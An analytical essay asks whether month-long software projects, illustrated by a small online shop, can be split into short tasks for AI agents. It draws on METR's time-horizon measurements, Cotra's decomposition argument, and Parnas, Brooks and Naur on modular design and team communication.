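# Can month-long software projects be split into short tasks that AI agents already handle?

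## What a task horizon measures, and what a month-long project contains

A small online shop takes one software engineer about a month to build, where a month means 167 working hours. The engineer builds a checkout where customers pay and an inventory panel where the owner tracks stock. Both rest on a data model, which defines what a product, an order and a customer are and how the system stores them. The less visible work includes deciding whether an item leaves the stock when a customer puts it in the basket or when the payment clears, and whether a price change applies to earlier orders that are still unpaid. The engineer makes such decisions early, often without writing them down, and later code in both the checkout and the panel relies on them.

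AI agents are language models with tools that let them write code, run it and fix what breaks. The best of them now finish many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To handle a month-long project, such as building an online shop, we could wait for better models or split the project into shorter tasks, which is called decomposition. If the shop amounts to forty-odd tasks of four hours each, plus a little coordination, then agents that are good at four-hour tasks could perhaps build it already. If most of the difficulty is in the decisions that tie the pieces together, the same agents could complete every piece and still deliver a shop that accepts orders for out-of-stock goods. Forecasters of software automation have to judge how well decomposition works, because agents are usually measured by the length of the tasks they can complete.

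### How METR obtains a time horizon

The task horizon is a measure from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's suite held 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, which takes about three seconds, is to pick the shell script out of four file names. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for simulating stock trades run thirty times faster. To time the tasks, METR first recruited professionals with about five years' experience on average and had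 them attempt most of the suite. It took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, and made its own estimates for 21 tasks that had no human times.

Agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and a program scored every attempt. Where a task had a graded score, the researchers set a pass mark at human level, so that each attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each agent they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

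$$p = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes humans time *t*, while *h* and *β* are fitted to that agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. *β* determines how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from eight to sixteen. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 0.8, and Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

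Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon one fifth as long, 3.2 hours. Then *β* is about 0.86 (with natural logarithms), and the curve gives the agent an 86% chance of completing a two-hour task and about a 12% chance of completing the whole 167-hour shop. The 12% is an extrapolation and isn't reliable, because the longest tasks in the original suite took about 30 hours.

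The curve is a simplification even within the range of the data. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly evenly elsewhere. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This is a reason for some care with arguments that treat all tenfold gains as equivalent, including the gain that would take agents from a day to a fortnight.

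### Running time, delegation and whose hours count

METR explains on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to the same page. In a note that METR published in January 2026, Thomas Kwa, the original paper's first author, defined the horizon more exactly as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

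A manager also can't assume that an agent will handle every task shorter than its horizon. By definition, the success rate at the horizon is only 50%, and the failures cluster in particular tasks. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its horizon as METR then measured it, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a piece of the shop is among the tasks the agent always fails, trying again will not help. Kwa adds that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors are costly and hard to spot. He also doubts that doubling the horizon halves the human labour, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways.

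How well agents do a task depends on the kind of work as well as its length. According to Kwa's note, horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because the models' vision was poor. The shop's checkout needs this kind of work, because somebody has to look at it on a phone to notice that the "pay" button has slid off the screen. Agents' performance is similarly uneven on research work inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours.

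METR's figures are the hours taken by skilled people who came to each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. Each person worked alone, so the figures also don't show the calendar time a team would need. Kwa and colleagues tested how much prior context matters on a small set of real repairs to METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained that code. The AI agents' success matched what METR's curve predicts from the contractors' times, but fell short of what it predicts from the maintainers' times.

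By the fourth week, the shop's engineer knows the code and might need an hour to change how refunds restore stock. If the ratio from METR's repairs applied here, the same change would take a worker without that knowledge 5 to 18 hours. A month that the engineer records as 167 one-hour tasks could consist of much longer tasks for a series of workers, each new to the code. The experiment was small and covered one organisation's code, so the exact ratio should not be generalised far, but it is hard to doubt that newcomers take longer.

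### The figures at the end of 2026

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and estimated the task horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. The suite included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

The suite was even less adequate for measuring the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally. The month-long shop project is more than thirty horizons long at the low end of that interval and about two and a half at the high end. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated,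 meaning that it had too few tasks left that the best models fail. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's latest measurements, which use a newer suite of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added more open-ended work and tasks that would take humans far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites *The Information* for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about one working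 week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the claim refers to a 50% horizon, that is some 40 hours, or a quarter of the shop project. Faisal also notes that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so measurements on long tasks still have the weakness they had in the old suite.

ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous analyst on the forum LessWrong, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between one person's time and another's moved individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn a 40-hour horizon into anything from 17 hours to 92. So the trend, which Kwa and colleagues first extended to a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031,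 is better supported than any estimate of how large a piece of the shop an agent can take on today.

### Why a longer horizon would not answer the question

Even with better data, the definition of a task would still pose a problem. METR wants its tasks to be coherent units that "can't be trivially split into independent pieces". It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task. Its model of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

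Anyone comparing the shop with an agent's horizon must first decide whether the shop is one 167-hour task or several shorter tasks for the same customer. METR's curve can't settle that dispute because it takes the answer as an input.

Kwa raises a second problem in his METR note. All the tasks in the suite he describes are self-contained, whereas most months-long human work requires collaboration. He asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that the AI could replace a person who gets the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job unsupervised. He thinks there is no right answer, because the suite had no tasks with repeated human interaction. An engineer building the shop will go back to the owner a dozen times in the month, and each conversation can change the remaining tasks.

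Tasks also differ in how quickly mistakes show up. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness" on 16 features, such as novelty and an environment that changes during the work. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, though they improved at a similar rate on both. The November suite required more judgement. Faisal reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations for its own research and that its staff found none of them good enough to use, although the best attempt, by Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar". Choosing the shop's data model also takes judgement, though less of it. A poor choice can pass every test in the first week and cause problems in the fourth, when the owner asks for gift cards.

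### Two ways to divide the work

A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a month's worth of code, messages and test results can exceed it. The software around the model, called a scaffold, supplies the tools, the working loop and usually some form of memory. A scaffold can also run several agents. Commonly, one agent or a person acts as the orchestrator, which divides the project, assigns the pieces to worker agents and combines the results. A checker, which can be a set of automatic tests, a human reviewer or another model, must then accept or reject the workers' output.

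The orchestrator can split the shop between agents. If one builds the checkout while another builds the inventory panel, they finish sooner than one agent would. But neither can see the other's work, so they may make incompatible assumptions. For example, the checkout agent might reserve stock when a customer adds an item to the basket, while the inventory agent reserves it at payment. Each part would pass its own tests, and the fault would appear only when someone combined them.

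The orchestrator can also divide work on the shop into successive sessions. One worker builds for a few hours and stops, then a new one reads the code and the handover notes and continues. Only one worker touches the code at a time, so they cannot collide in this way, but the split saves no calendar time. The risk is that the notes omit something the next worker needs, such as an approach that the previous worker tried and abandoned, or the reason for an odd-looking line. Of METR's two examples, the maths problems could be split among parallel workers with no loss, while the debugging job would suffer badly from a change of worker halfway through. Most real projects need both kinds of splitting, and evidence that one works is only weak evidence that the other does.

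METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), where it observed that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. This observation could support arguments both for and against splitting up projects. If long sequences are the weak point, shorter ones should help. But someone still has to string the pieces together, and if an AI orchestrator does it, it may struggle with that sequence too.

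Some people think a month-long project like the shop consists mostly of tasks that each take hours or days, so agents with modest task horizons could complete it under a competent human or AI orchestrator. Others think much of the month goes into integration, architecture and building up knowledge of the project, which an orchestrator cannot hand out as separate tasks.

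## The case that long projects are bundles of short tasks

Cotra made the case for splitting on 5 March 2026, in the same post that gave the 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. By then AI agents had produced a web browser, a port of a very large game and a C compiler, which turns C code into processor instructions. Each would have taken a person many weeks or months. The results had flaws but were better than most people would have expected from the agents' measured horizons. Cotra noted that these projects had unusually precise specifications. She also wondered whether the idea of a time horizon starts to break down once a task takes several weeks.

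### Longer work is easier to divide

She compares tasks of increasing length. Debugging one failing test takes about an hour. The engineer prints a value, reads an error message and changes a line, and each step depends on what the previous one showed. If three people took one step each, they would spend most of the hour telling one another what they had seen.

A simple browser game takes about eight hours and has obvious parts, such as the rules, the graphics and the controls. But the rules depend on how the game draws its graphics, and writing the controls involves changing the game's main loop. Cotra thinks one person making a hundred small decisions would probably finish sooner than three people sharing the work.

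Dividing the work among several people starts to help with a month-long project such as the online shop. The project also benefits from a design document that explains how the parts fit together, and from tickets, which are short written descriptions of single jobs. For projects that would take one person several years, teams nearly always set milestones and divide the work.

Cotra concludes that very few tasks are intrinsically a year long in the way that fixing a simple bug is intrinsically an hour long, though a mathematician's year-long struggle with one conjecture may be an exception. She compares most large software projects to a school test with 100 questions, which is really 100 tasks of 30 seconds each. In her view, a project of many person-months is a collection of tasks that take a few weeks each.

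Those pieces are large. If "a few weeks" means 80 to 120 working hours, a 2,000-hour project contains about 17 to 25 pieces, but the 167-hour shop contains only one or two. Her browser game is also hard to divide at eight hours. Her examples therefore support splitting a year's work into two-week pieces much better than splitting the shop into just over 40 four-hour tasks.

Cotra concludes that if an extreme version of this picture is true, agents that can consistently do tasks of about 80 hours should be able to make continuous progress on projects of any size. Manager agents would spend their working week dividing up the current goal, and worker agents would each carry out a piece. All of them would keep records good enough that no single agent had to understand the whole project. Cotra expects that this "probably won't fully work", but thinks it might work surprisingly well for many software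 projects.

If "consistently" in Cotra's condition means four times out of five, and the 80% horizon remains four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, agents would need a 50% horizon of 320 to 480 hours to meet it. On METR's curve, such an agent would have about a two-in-three chance of building the whole shop without splitting it up. Cotra's claim therefore matters most for projects much longer than a month.

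### Solo time and team time

Cotra credits Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, with a related conjecture that the calendar time a large team needs for a task may reflect the task's intrinsic difficulty better than the time one person needs alone. In one of his examples, counting the mentions of a horse in *Anna Karenina* might take one reader ten hours, but 300 people with a page each could do it in about a minute.

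METR keeps such tasks out of its suite. In March, the suite's tasks ran from one second to perhaps 20 hours, and Cotra says solo time and team time were very similar across that range. She expects them to diverge on longer tasks. If they do, and if Cunningham is right about difficulty, horizons measured in solo time should start to grow faster than exponentially.

To see why, let *C* be the agents' horizon in team time and *S* the solo time of the same tasks. The growth rate of the solo-time horizon is then a product of two factors:

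$$\frac{d\ln S}{dt}=\frac{d\ln S}{d\ln C}\cdot\frac{d\ln C}{dt}$$

The first factor is the number of times solo time doubles whenever team time doubles. On short tasks it equals one, because the two times are the same. The second factor is the growth rate in team time, which we can assume is steady. If the first factor rose to 1.5 and stayed there, growth in the solo-time horizon would speed up once and then continue exponentially at the new rate. Sustained growth faster than an exponential requires the first factor to keep rising, so the work must become more divisible with each further increase in project length.

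The table shows such a case. The team times are invented, and the team-time horizon doubles every four months.

| Project | Solo time (hours) | Team time (hours) | Solo doublings per team doubling, since the previous row | Months for the solo-time horizon to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser game | 8 | 8 | 1.0 (from shorter tasks) | 4.0 |
| Online shop | 167 | 60 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Year-long product | 2,000 | 240 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

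Cotra thought in March that the faster growth should start "about now", but the figures since then show no clear sign of it. She estimated that the doubling time during 2025 was about 3.5 months, and Faisal's November article gave about 3.6 months for recent models. This is a weak test of the conjecture, though, because METR picks tasks that are hard to split. Solo time and team time may therefore stay close in its suite even if they diverge in ordinary projects.

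Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could also hide an acceleration or create a false one. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa reports Cunningham's own warning that a systematic error in the estimates for longer tasks could distort how much progress seemed to speed up in 2025. Kwa also mentions a separate argument that growth should eventually speed up because an artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon, which no exponential curve reaches. Even a clear acceleration would therefore not prove that divisible projects caused it.

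### A horizon for divided work

Some forecasters have suggested defining the horizon in a way that accounts for dividing up work. The definition would depend on the smallest *T* for which an unlimited supply of people could finish a task if each worked on it for *T* hours and then left for good.

For some very large projects, *T* may be only a few days. One example is rebuilding an existing program when the original and a full set of tests are available. A newcomer can pick one failing test, run the original to see what should happen, write the missing code and rerun the tests to check that nothing else has broken, all without knowing much about the rest of the project. Searching a program for security holes is similar, because different people can look in different places and then concentrate on the most promising leads.

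Many workers who each stayed only a short time would also predictably make many mistakes in anything the tests did not cover, and their code would be hard to maintain. If agents do well on huge rebuilding projects mainly because such projects divide easily, they should do noticeably worse on equally long projects that are hard to divide.

More exactly, the decomposed horizon is the shift length *T* at which an AI has a 50% chance of matching a team of humans who are each replaced after *T* hours. The team's total labour is capped at about 100 times what the task normally requires, because otherwise a large enough team could finish some tasks by trying almost everything, and a tiny *T* would mean little.

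The shop normally takes 167 hours, so the cap is 16,700. Suppose every newcomer spends five hours reading the code and the handover notes, and one hour writing notes for the next person. With *L* for the normal length of the project and *c* for these six hours of overhead, the team needs roughly

$$\text{total hours}=L\cdot\frac{T}{T-c}$$

With eight-hour shifts, each person contributes two hours of new work. The shop takes 84 people and 672 hours, about four times the normal labour. With 40-hour shifts, each person contributes 34 hours, so five people finish in 200 hours. With six-hour shifts, the shop never gets built because everyone spends the whole shift reading and writing notes.

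The cap hardly restricts this team, which reaches it only when shifts fall to about six hours and four minutes, with each person adding less than four minutes of new work. The overhead and the longest piece of thinking that one person must do in a single stretch limit *T* far more. If someone needs 20 hours to work out the data model and can't hand over a half-formed idea, *T* can't be below 20 hours, however many people are available.

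A decomposed horizon also means something different from an ordinary horizon of the same length. An AI with an ordinary one-week horizon completes half of all week-long tasks. An AI with a decomposed horizon of one week has an even chance of matching a large team whose members each work for one week, and such a team might finish a project lasting many months. The second AI could greatly speed up AI research, while the first would matter much less.

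Team time is an upper limit on *T*. If a team of newcomers can finish the shop in 60 hours, none of them has worked on it for longer than that, so *T* is at most 60 hours as long as their total labour stays under the cap. *T* can be much lower than team time. Suppose a project consists of fifty database upgrades that must happen in order, each requiring only a look at the current database. A large team could hardly finish sooner than one person, but a different newcomer could do each upgrade, so team time would overstate how long an agent has to keep track of the project.

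Measuring *T* directly would be expensive, because one trial of the shop with eight-hour shifts would take about four work-months, and researchers would need several trials at several shift lengths. They would also have to decide how much the AI may spend. According to METR's *Notes*, Cunningham's *Metrics of Agent Ability* (July 2026) surveys ways of comparing agents with people as spending changes.

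### Why agents might suit divided work

Few managers would let engineers spend six hours of every eight on reading and handover notes. Agents are much cheaper and more patient than people, so Cotra thinks it would be practical for them to track tasks and document their work far more thoroughly than human teams do. A worker agent on the shop could record every decision about stock and refunds, every approach it abandoned and every assumption it made about the checkout.

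Agents also seem to be much better than people at taking in the state of a complicated project, provided somebody has written it down reasonably clearly. In the worked example, this skill matters more than cheap labour. Quicker reading would have allowed shorter shifts because it reduces *c*, whereas extra hours would not have, because the human team was already far below the labour cap.

Because of these strengths, agents may be able to work with shorter pieces than people could, so human teams are an imperfect guide to how finely a project can be split for agents. Neither strength helps with knowledge that people didn't record because they didn't realise it would matter.

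### The orchestrator argument

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that once agents' time horizon (the length of task they can complete) reaches some number of hours *T*, an orchestrator should be able to split a project of any length into *T*-hour pieces. A system of such agents could then complete much longer tasks. The commenter expects the horizon to "go vertical" at that point for well-specified tasks that don't need a lot of computing power, and weakly guesses that eight-hour pieces would be enough for most tasks.

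This argument depends on an unstated assumption that agents can also divide the project, check the pieces and put them together, either within *T* hours or by splitting that work into shorter tasks. If the coordination takes a month of continuous attention, agents with eight-hour horizons still need someone else to do it.

The commenter challenges anyone who denies that such a *T* exists to say what a human would do to unblock agents that can handle a day's work but get stuck on a week-long "ball of complexity". A person who solves a week-long problem also works in sittings of a few hours, but on Friday they remember what failed on Tuesday, as METR's debugging example requires. Where notes can replace that memory, each sitting could be a separate task, and the challenge succeeds.

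A good deal of the work on a "well-specified" project is also done before the project reaches the orchestrator. Whoever wrote a full specification of the shop would already have made many of the decisions that tie the checkout to the inventory panel. An orchestrator that starts from such a document has an easier job than an engineer who starts with the owner's wishes, so success on well-specified projects is weaker evidence about ordinary ones.

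We can check the eight-hour guess against today's agents. If the best agents now have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, as Faisal's article suggests, the usual ratio puts their 80% horizon at roughly seven to ten hours. If the guess is right and an 80% success rate on each piece is enough, agents should already be able to complete well-specified projects of almost any length. Cotra's 80-hour figure does not imply this, because no agent has yet shown that it can do 80-hour tasks consistently.

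### Do the people who divide the work need long horizons?

The main evidence for the bundle view is that human teams do divide long projects. But they often have no choice. A company that wants ten person-years of software within a year must divide the work among many engineers, even if the pieces fit together badly and the engineers spend half their time in meetings. This shows that large projects can be divided, but it is little evidence of how much extra work this creates or what the people in charge have to know.

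The engineers in those teams also stay on the project. Someone who closes a four-hour ticket on the shop's checkout may have worked on the shop for three weeks, and may have heard over lunch that the owner is considering gift cards. That engineer brings much more than four hours of knowledge to the ticket. The lead who wrote the design document is still there when two parts conflict, and remembers why the document favoured one approach. In the team that defines the decomposed horizon, everyone, including the lead, leaves after *T* hours, so ordinary teams offer little evidence about how well that would work.

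Experiments with agent teams give some idea of what the lead has to do. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a lead agent had between two and sixteen workers for programming tasks that came with a working reference program. In the teams whose workers did the planning, each worker ran the reference program about seven times and reported to the lead. The reports totaled 17,000 characters with two workers and 75,000 with sixteen. The extra workers gathered more information, but the lead still had to read it, turn it into one program and write essentially all the code.

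This was partly because the researchers had told the workers to plan. Also, 75,000 characters, perhaps 12,000 words, isn't much for a current model to read at once. The advantage of a team over a single agent generally shrank as the tasks got harder, which counts against the bundle view. The exception was teams with guidance to share the implementation, which generally did worst on the easy tasks. A hard task is not necessarily a long one, so the result doesn't refute Cotra, but it is a reason to doubt that adding workers will help most where a single agent struggles.

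Whether agents could handle projects of any size depends on how coordination grows with the size of the project. Suppose coordination takes a tenth of a project's hours and one agent must do all of it. The shop would then need about 17 hours of coordination, and a 2,000-hour product would need 200. Agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could run an 800-hour project, ten times longer than their own limit, but not the 2,000-hour product.

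To go further, the agents would have to divide the coordination too. Three managers could share the 200 hours, and a fourth agent could spend 20 hours coordinating them. Large companies do something similar with layers of managers, but their directors usually stay for years and remember why the company abandoned the previous plan. A director who started each fortnight with only the written records would be doing a different job, and companies have little experience of how well anyone can do it.

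## The case that long projects resist division

Doubts about splitting up software projects long predate AI agents, and much of the argument still comes from three texts published in 1972, 1975 and 1985. Together they suggest that choosing a project's pieces and deciding how they will fit is itself a long task, and that mistakes in this work show up late.

Critics of splitting tend to mix three claims: that it costs too much, that it lowers quality, and that it is impossible for some projects. Only impossibility would make long horizons strictly necessary, because a single person or agent would have to do some of the thinking over weeks, which would keep the decomposed horizon long. If splitting only costs too much, a customer with enough money can still use agents with short horizons. If it lowers quality, long horizons are necessary only for customers who need better software than a divided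 team can deliver.

### Where to cut

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) divides one indexing program into modules in two different ways. The program reads lines of text, makes new versions of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. To "red wool scarf" it adds "wool scarf red" and "scarf red wool", so a reader can find the line under any of its words. A good programmer could write the program in a week or two, but Parnas treated it as if it were a large project because a real one would have been too long to discuss thoroughly.

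One division, which most programmers would probably choose, follows the order of the program's steps. One module (a part of the program that one person or group is responsible for) reads the lines into memory. Other modules work out the shifted versions, sort them and print them, and a small control module runs the rest in order. All the modules use the stored text directly, so everyone has to know exactly how the characters are arranged in memory.

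In the other division, a line-storage module holds the text, and the other modules access it only through requests such as "the third character of the second word in line five". The module for shifted lines works the same way, so the rest of the program doesn't depend on whether that module stores the lines or computes them when needed. Parnas called this principle information hiding, because each module hides one design decision from the others.

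He then listed decisions that were likely to change, and worked out which modules each change would affect.

| Change | Modules affected if the division follows the steps | Modules affected if each module hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| The input has a new format | Input | Input |
| Memory can't hold all the lines at once | All | Line storage |
| Characters need a different layout in memory | All | Line storage |
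| The program stores shifted lines instead of an index to them | Shifting, sorting, printing | Shifting |
| The program sorts entries as it needs them, not all at once | Sorting, printing | Sorting |

The two finished programs could be identical, but the step-by-step division requires the groups to design the shared memory formats together, which is a major part of the work. In the other division, they mainly have to agree on the names of some functions and the values that pass between them, so they can start working separately much earlier.

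Dividing the online shop involves similar choices. If the checkout, the refund page and the sales report all read the payment records directly, each may rely on the assumption that a customer pays for an order with one card. When the owner asks to accept gift cards, all three have to change. If a payments module hides how customers pay from the rest of the shop, one worker can make most of the change. But whoever divided the shop in the first week had to guess that payment methods would change.

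Even Parnas made a mistake in his better division. He specified the order in which the shifting module lists its lines, although the other modules didn't need that order, and so ruled out a design that produced the lines already sorted. He noticed the mistake only in hindsight, after students had successfully built the program from his division.

His paper supports both sides. It shows that dividing a project well lets people work separately, and that finding such a division takes foresight. Using agents doesn't remove the need for that foresight. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic warns against having one agent write features, another write tests and a third review the code, because each handoff loses context. That division of work is close to the step-by-step division.

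Repairing a bad cut takes more than rewriting code, though defenders of splitting can fairly reply that agents make the rewriting quick. If the payment records turn out to be a problem, agents could rewrite all three affected parts overnight, so the number of modules that need work, which the table above counts, matters less. But as *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* points out, the old code had survived review, testing and real use, whereas somebody has to verify the new code from the beginning. If the shop is already open, the rewrite must also preserve customers' orders stored in the old format. Somebody also has to realise that faults in three places come from one bad cut, which is hard for a worker who sees only one of them.

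### Communication and unity of design

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) objected to measuring projects in person-months, because people and months are interchangeable only when workers don't have to communicate, as in picking cotton. He drew on his experience managing OS/360, an IBM operating system that took roughly 5,000 person-years of work.

Sharing a project among workers adds two kinds of work, training and communication. Every worker has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, so total training time rises in proportion to the number of workers. If each part also has to be coordinated separately with every other part, *n* workers have to coordinate in *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 workers and 4,950 for 100.

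Suppose the 167 hours of work on the shop divide perfectly among *n* people, but every pair has to spend *m* hours talking. Leaving out training, the calendar time in working hours is

$$D(n)=\frac{167}{n}+m(n-1)$$

If each pair of people must talk for one hour, the fastest team has 13 people and finishes in about 25 hours. A team of 30 would need about 35 hours, and a team of 100 would need about 101, nearly all of it spent talking.

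Brooks was writing about people, who need training and can't copy what they know into a colleague's head. A new agent can easily start with a copy of what another agent has read, as long as it fits in the context window. This removes much of the training and should also reduce *m*. But the best team size grows only with the square root of the factor by which *m* falls. If agents need six minutes per pair instead of an hour, the best team grows to 41 and the shop takes about 8 hours. Cutting communication time tenfold therefore makes the project only about three times faster.

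*The Mythical Agent-Month* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes the developer Jason Gorman's view that lines of communication multiply whether team members are human or AI. The number of pairs does grow the same way for both, but the effort of communicating within each pair differs. An orchestrator can avoid most of these pairs, because 100 workers who report only to it need 100 channels instead of 4,950. But then everything the workers need to know about one another's work has to pass through the orchestrator's context window.

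Cost alone is therefore a weak objection to using agents, and the extra spending can even be the reason to use several. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* says multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Token use explained 80% of the variation in performance on a test of finding obscure information on the web. Web research is easier to divide than a shared codebase, though, so the result doesn't show that more spending would solve the shop's problems.

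The best-known warning in Brooks's book, that adding people to a late project makes it later, also partly applies to agents. In his example, three people have fallen a month behind on a four-month project, and their manager adds two more. One of the original three has to train the newcomers, and the team has to redivide the work into five parts, which wastes some of what it has already done. The project finishes no sooner than it would have without the newcomers. Agents would save most of the training time, but redividing the work could still waste finished code.

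Brooks was even more concerned about quality. He thought a system should above all reflect a single set of ideas, so its design should come from one person, or from a few who agree. On OS/360, ten architects offered to write the specifications in ten months, three months longer than the schedule allowed. The manager of 150 programmers said his team could do it on time. Brooks gave the job to the programmers, who finished three months late anyway and produced much worse specifications. He estimated that the lack of unity added a year to debugging. This is one manager's account of one project, and nobody tried the other plan for comparison.

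Brooks still advised sharing the work on large projects among many people, but leaving the design to very few of them. He recommended teams of ten in which one chief programmer designs and writes the program, while the others test it, build tools, discuss ideas and handle the paperwork. On a project with 200 people, only the 20 chief programmers would then have to coordinate with each other, which reduces the number of pairs from 19,900 to 190. An architect would be responsible for the whole system.

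### The understanding behind the code

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), Naur comes closest to saying that division is impossible. He thought the main product of programming was the programmers' understanding of how the program handles some part of the world, which he called a theory. A programmer who has this theory can say what each part of the program is for, justify how it works, and see how a new request resembles something the program already does.

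In his main example, group A had written a good compiler, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. Group A gave group B the code with notes, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. Group B was highly motivated, but in several important cases it proposed patches that would have spoiled the compiler's structure. The design already had facilities for what group B wanted, and the documentation discussed them at length. Members of group A spotted the problem immediately and suggested simple solutions.

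Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without help from group A. After about ten years, a mass of additions had made the original structure useless, though it was still visible. Naur concluded that rebuilding a program's theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He thought a new team should usually discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch.

The example supports a weaker conclusion. Group B did produce the compiler it wanted, and group A helped most by reviewing group B's proposals. A divided project might therefore need a long horizon for only one role, a long-serving reviewer who can recognise a bad patch, while the other workers come and go.

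Naur also argues, more generally, that programmers have to notice similarities that no set of rules can capture, much as people recognise faces. But a well-informed newcomer may already have this skill, even if nobody can write it down as rules. Language models also recognise many patterns for which nobody has written rules. Experiments are needed to determine whether they can recognise the right ones in an unfamiliar program.

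Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, disagrees with Naur, arguing that because coding agents remember nothing from one session to the next, the theory has to exist outside them, mainly in the code, where a machine can run and test it. But agents needing the theory to be in the code doesn't prove that all of it is there. Monperrus accepts that goals and the reasons for a choice can't be executed as code. Programmers can write these in comments, but no test will check them. A test on the shop can confirm that stock falls when a payment clears, but not that this is still what the owner wants.

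Written explanations can supply some of what is missing. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) argues that well-written prose is a very effective way to convey a program's theory. In a small experiment, *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) gave a model three small codebases that relied on rules the code did not enforce. Descriptions helped the model add to the code correctly when they stated the rule, but not when they restated readable code.

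But the researchers in that experiment knew which rule to write down. In Naur's example, the documentation also contained the right information, but group B failed to see that it applied. Agents might do better because they read more thoroughly than people, or they might overlook its relevance in the same way.

### Dividing a project is itself a long task

Even if long projects can be divided, as these replies suggest, somebody has to choose the pieces and their interfaces, meaning the agreed ways the pieces call one another and exchange data. To do this well, they have to know the customer's needs and foresee which decisions will change. If Brooks is right, only a few people can share this work without spoiling the design, and if Naur is right, some of what they learn will not make it into the specification.

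Cotra, who presented the case for splitting, accepts part of this. She suggests that dividing a six-month project into pieces that a team could complete without understanding the whole "might itself be, say, a 2 month task". Brooks also set aside a third of the schedule for planning, though neither figure comes from a measurement. But he expected his teams to stay with the project, and workers who know only their own piece would presumably need a more careful plan.

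If dividing a project always takes a third of its length, dividing the shop would take about 56 hours and dividing the six-month project about 334. Agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could then divide the shop but not the six-month project. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would probably fail to divide even the shop. Sharing out the design work as well would avoid this limit, but design is the part of a project that Brooks most wanted to keep together.

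Mistakes in the division can also stay hidden for a long time. Under Brooks's rule, planning is followed by coding for a sixth of the schedule, testing of components and early versions of the system for a quarter, and testing of the complete system for the last quarter. He found that many projects were on schedule until they reached system testing. On the shop, system testing would begin after about 125 hours, and by then a lot of other code might depend on a bad choice from the first week.

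Agents could assemble and test the whole shop every night, so they should find many incompatible pieces much sooner than the teams Brooks described. But tests only find faults that somebody has thought to test for, so they would miss a data model that can't handle gift cards.

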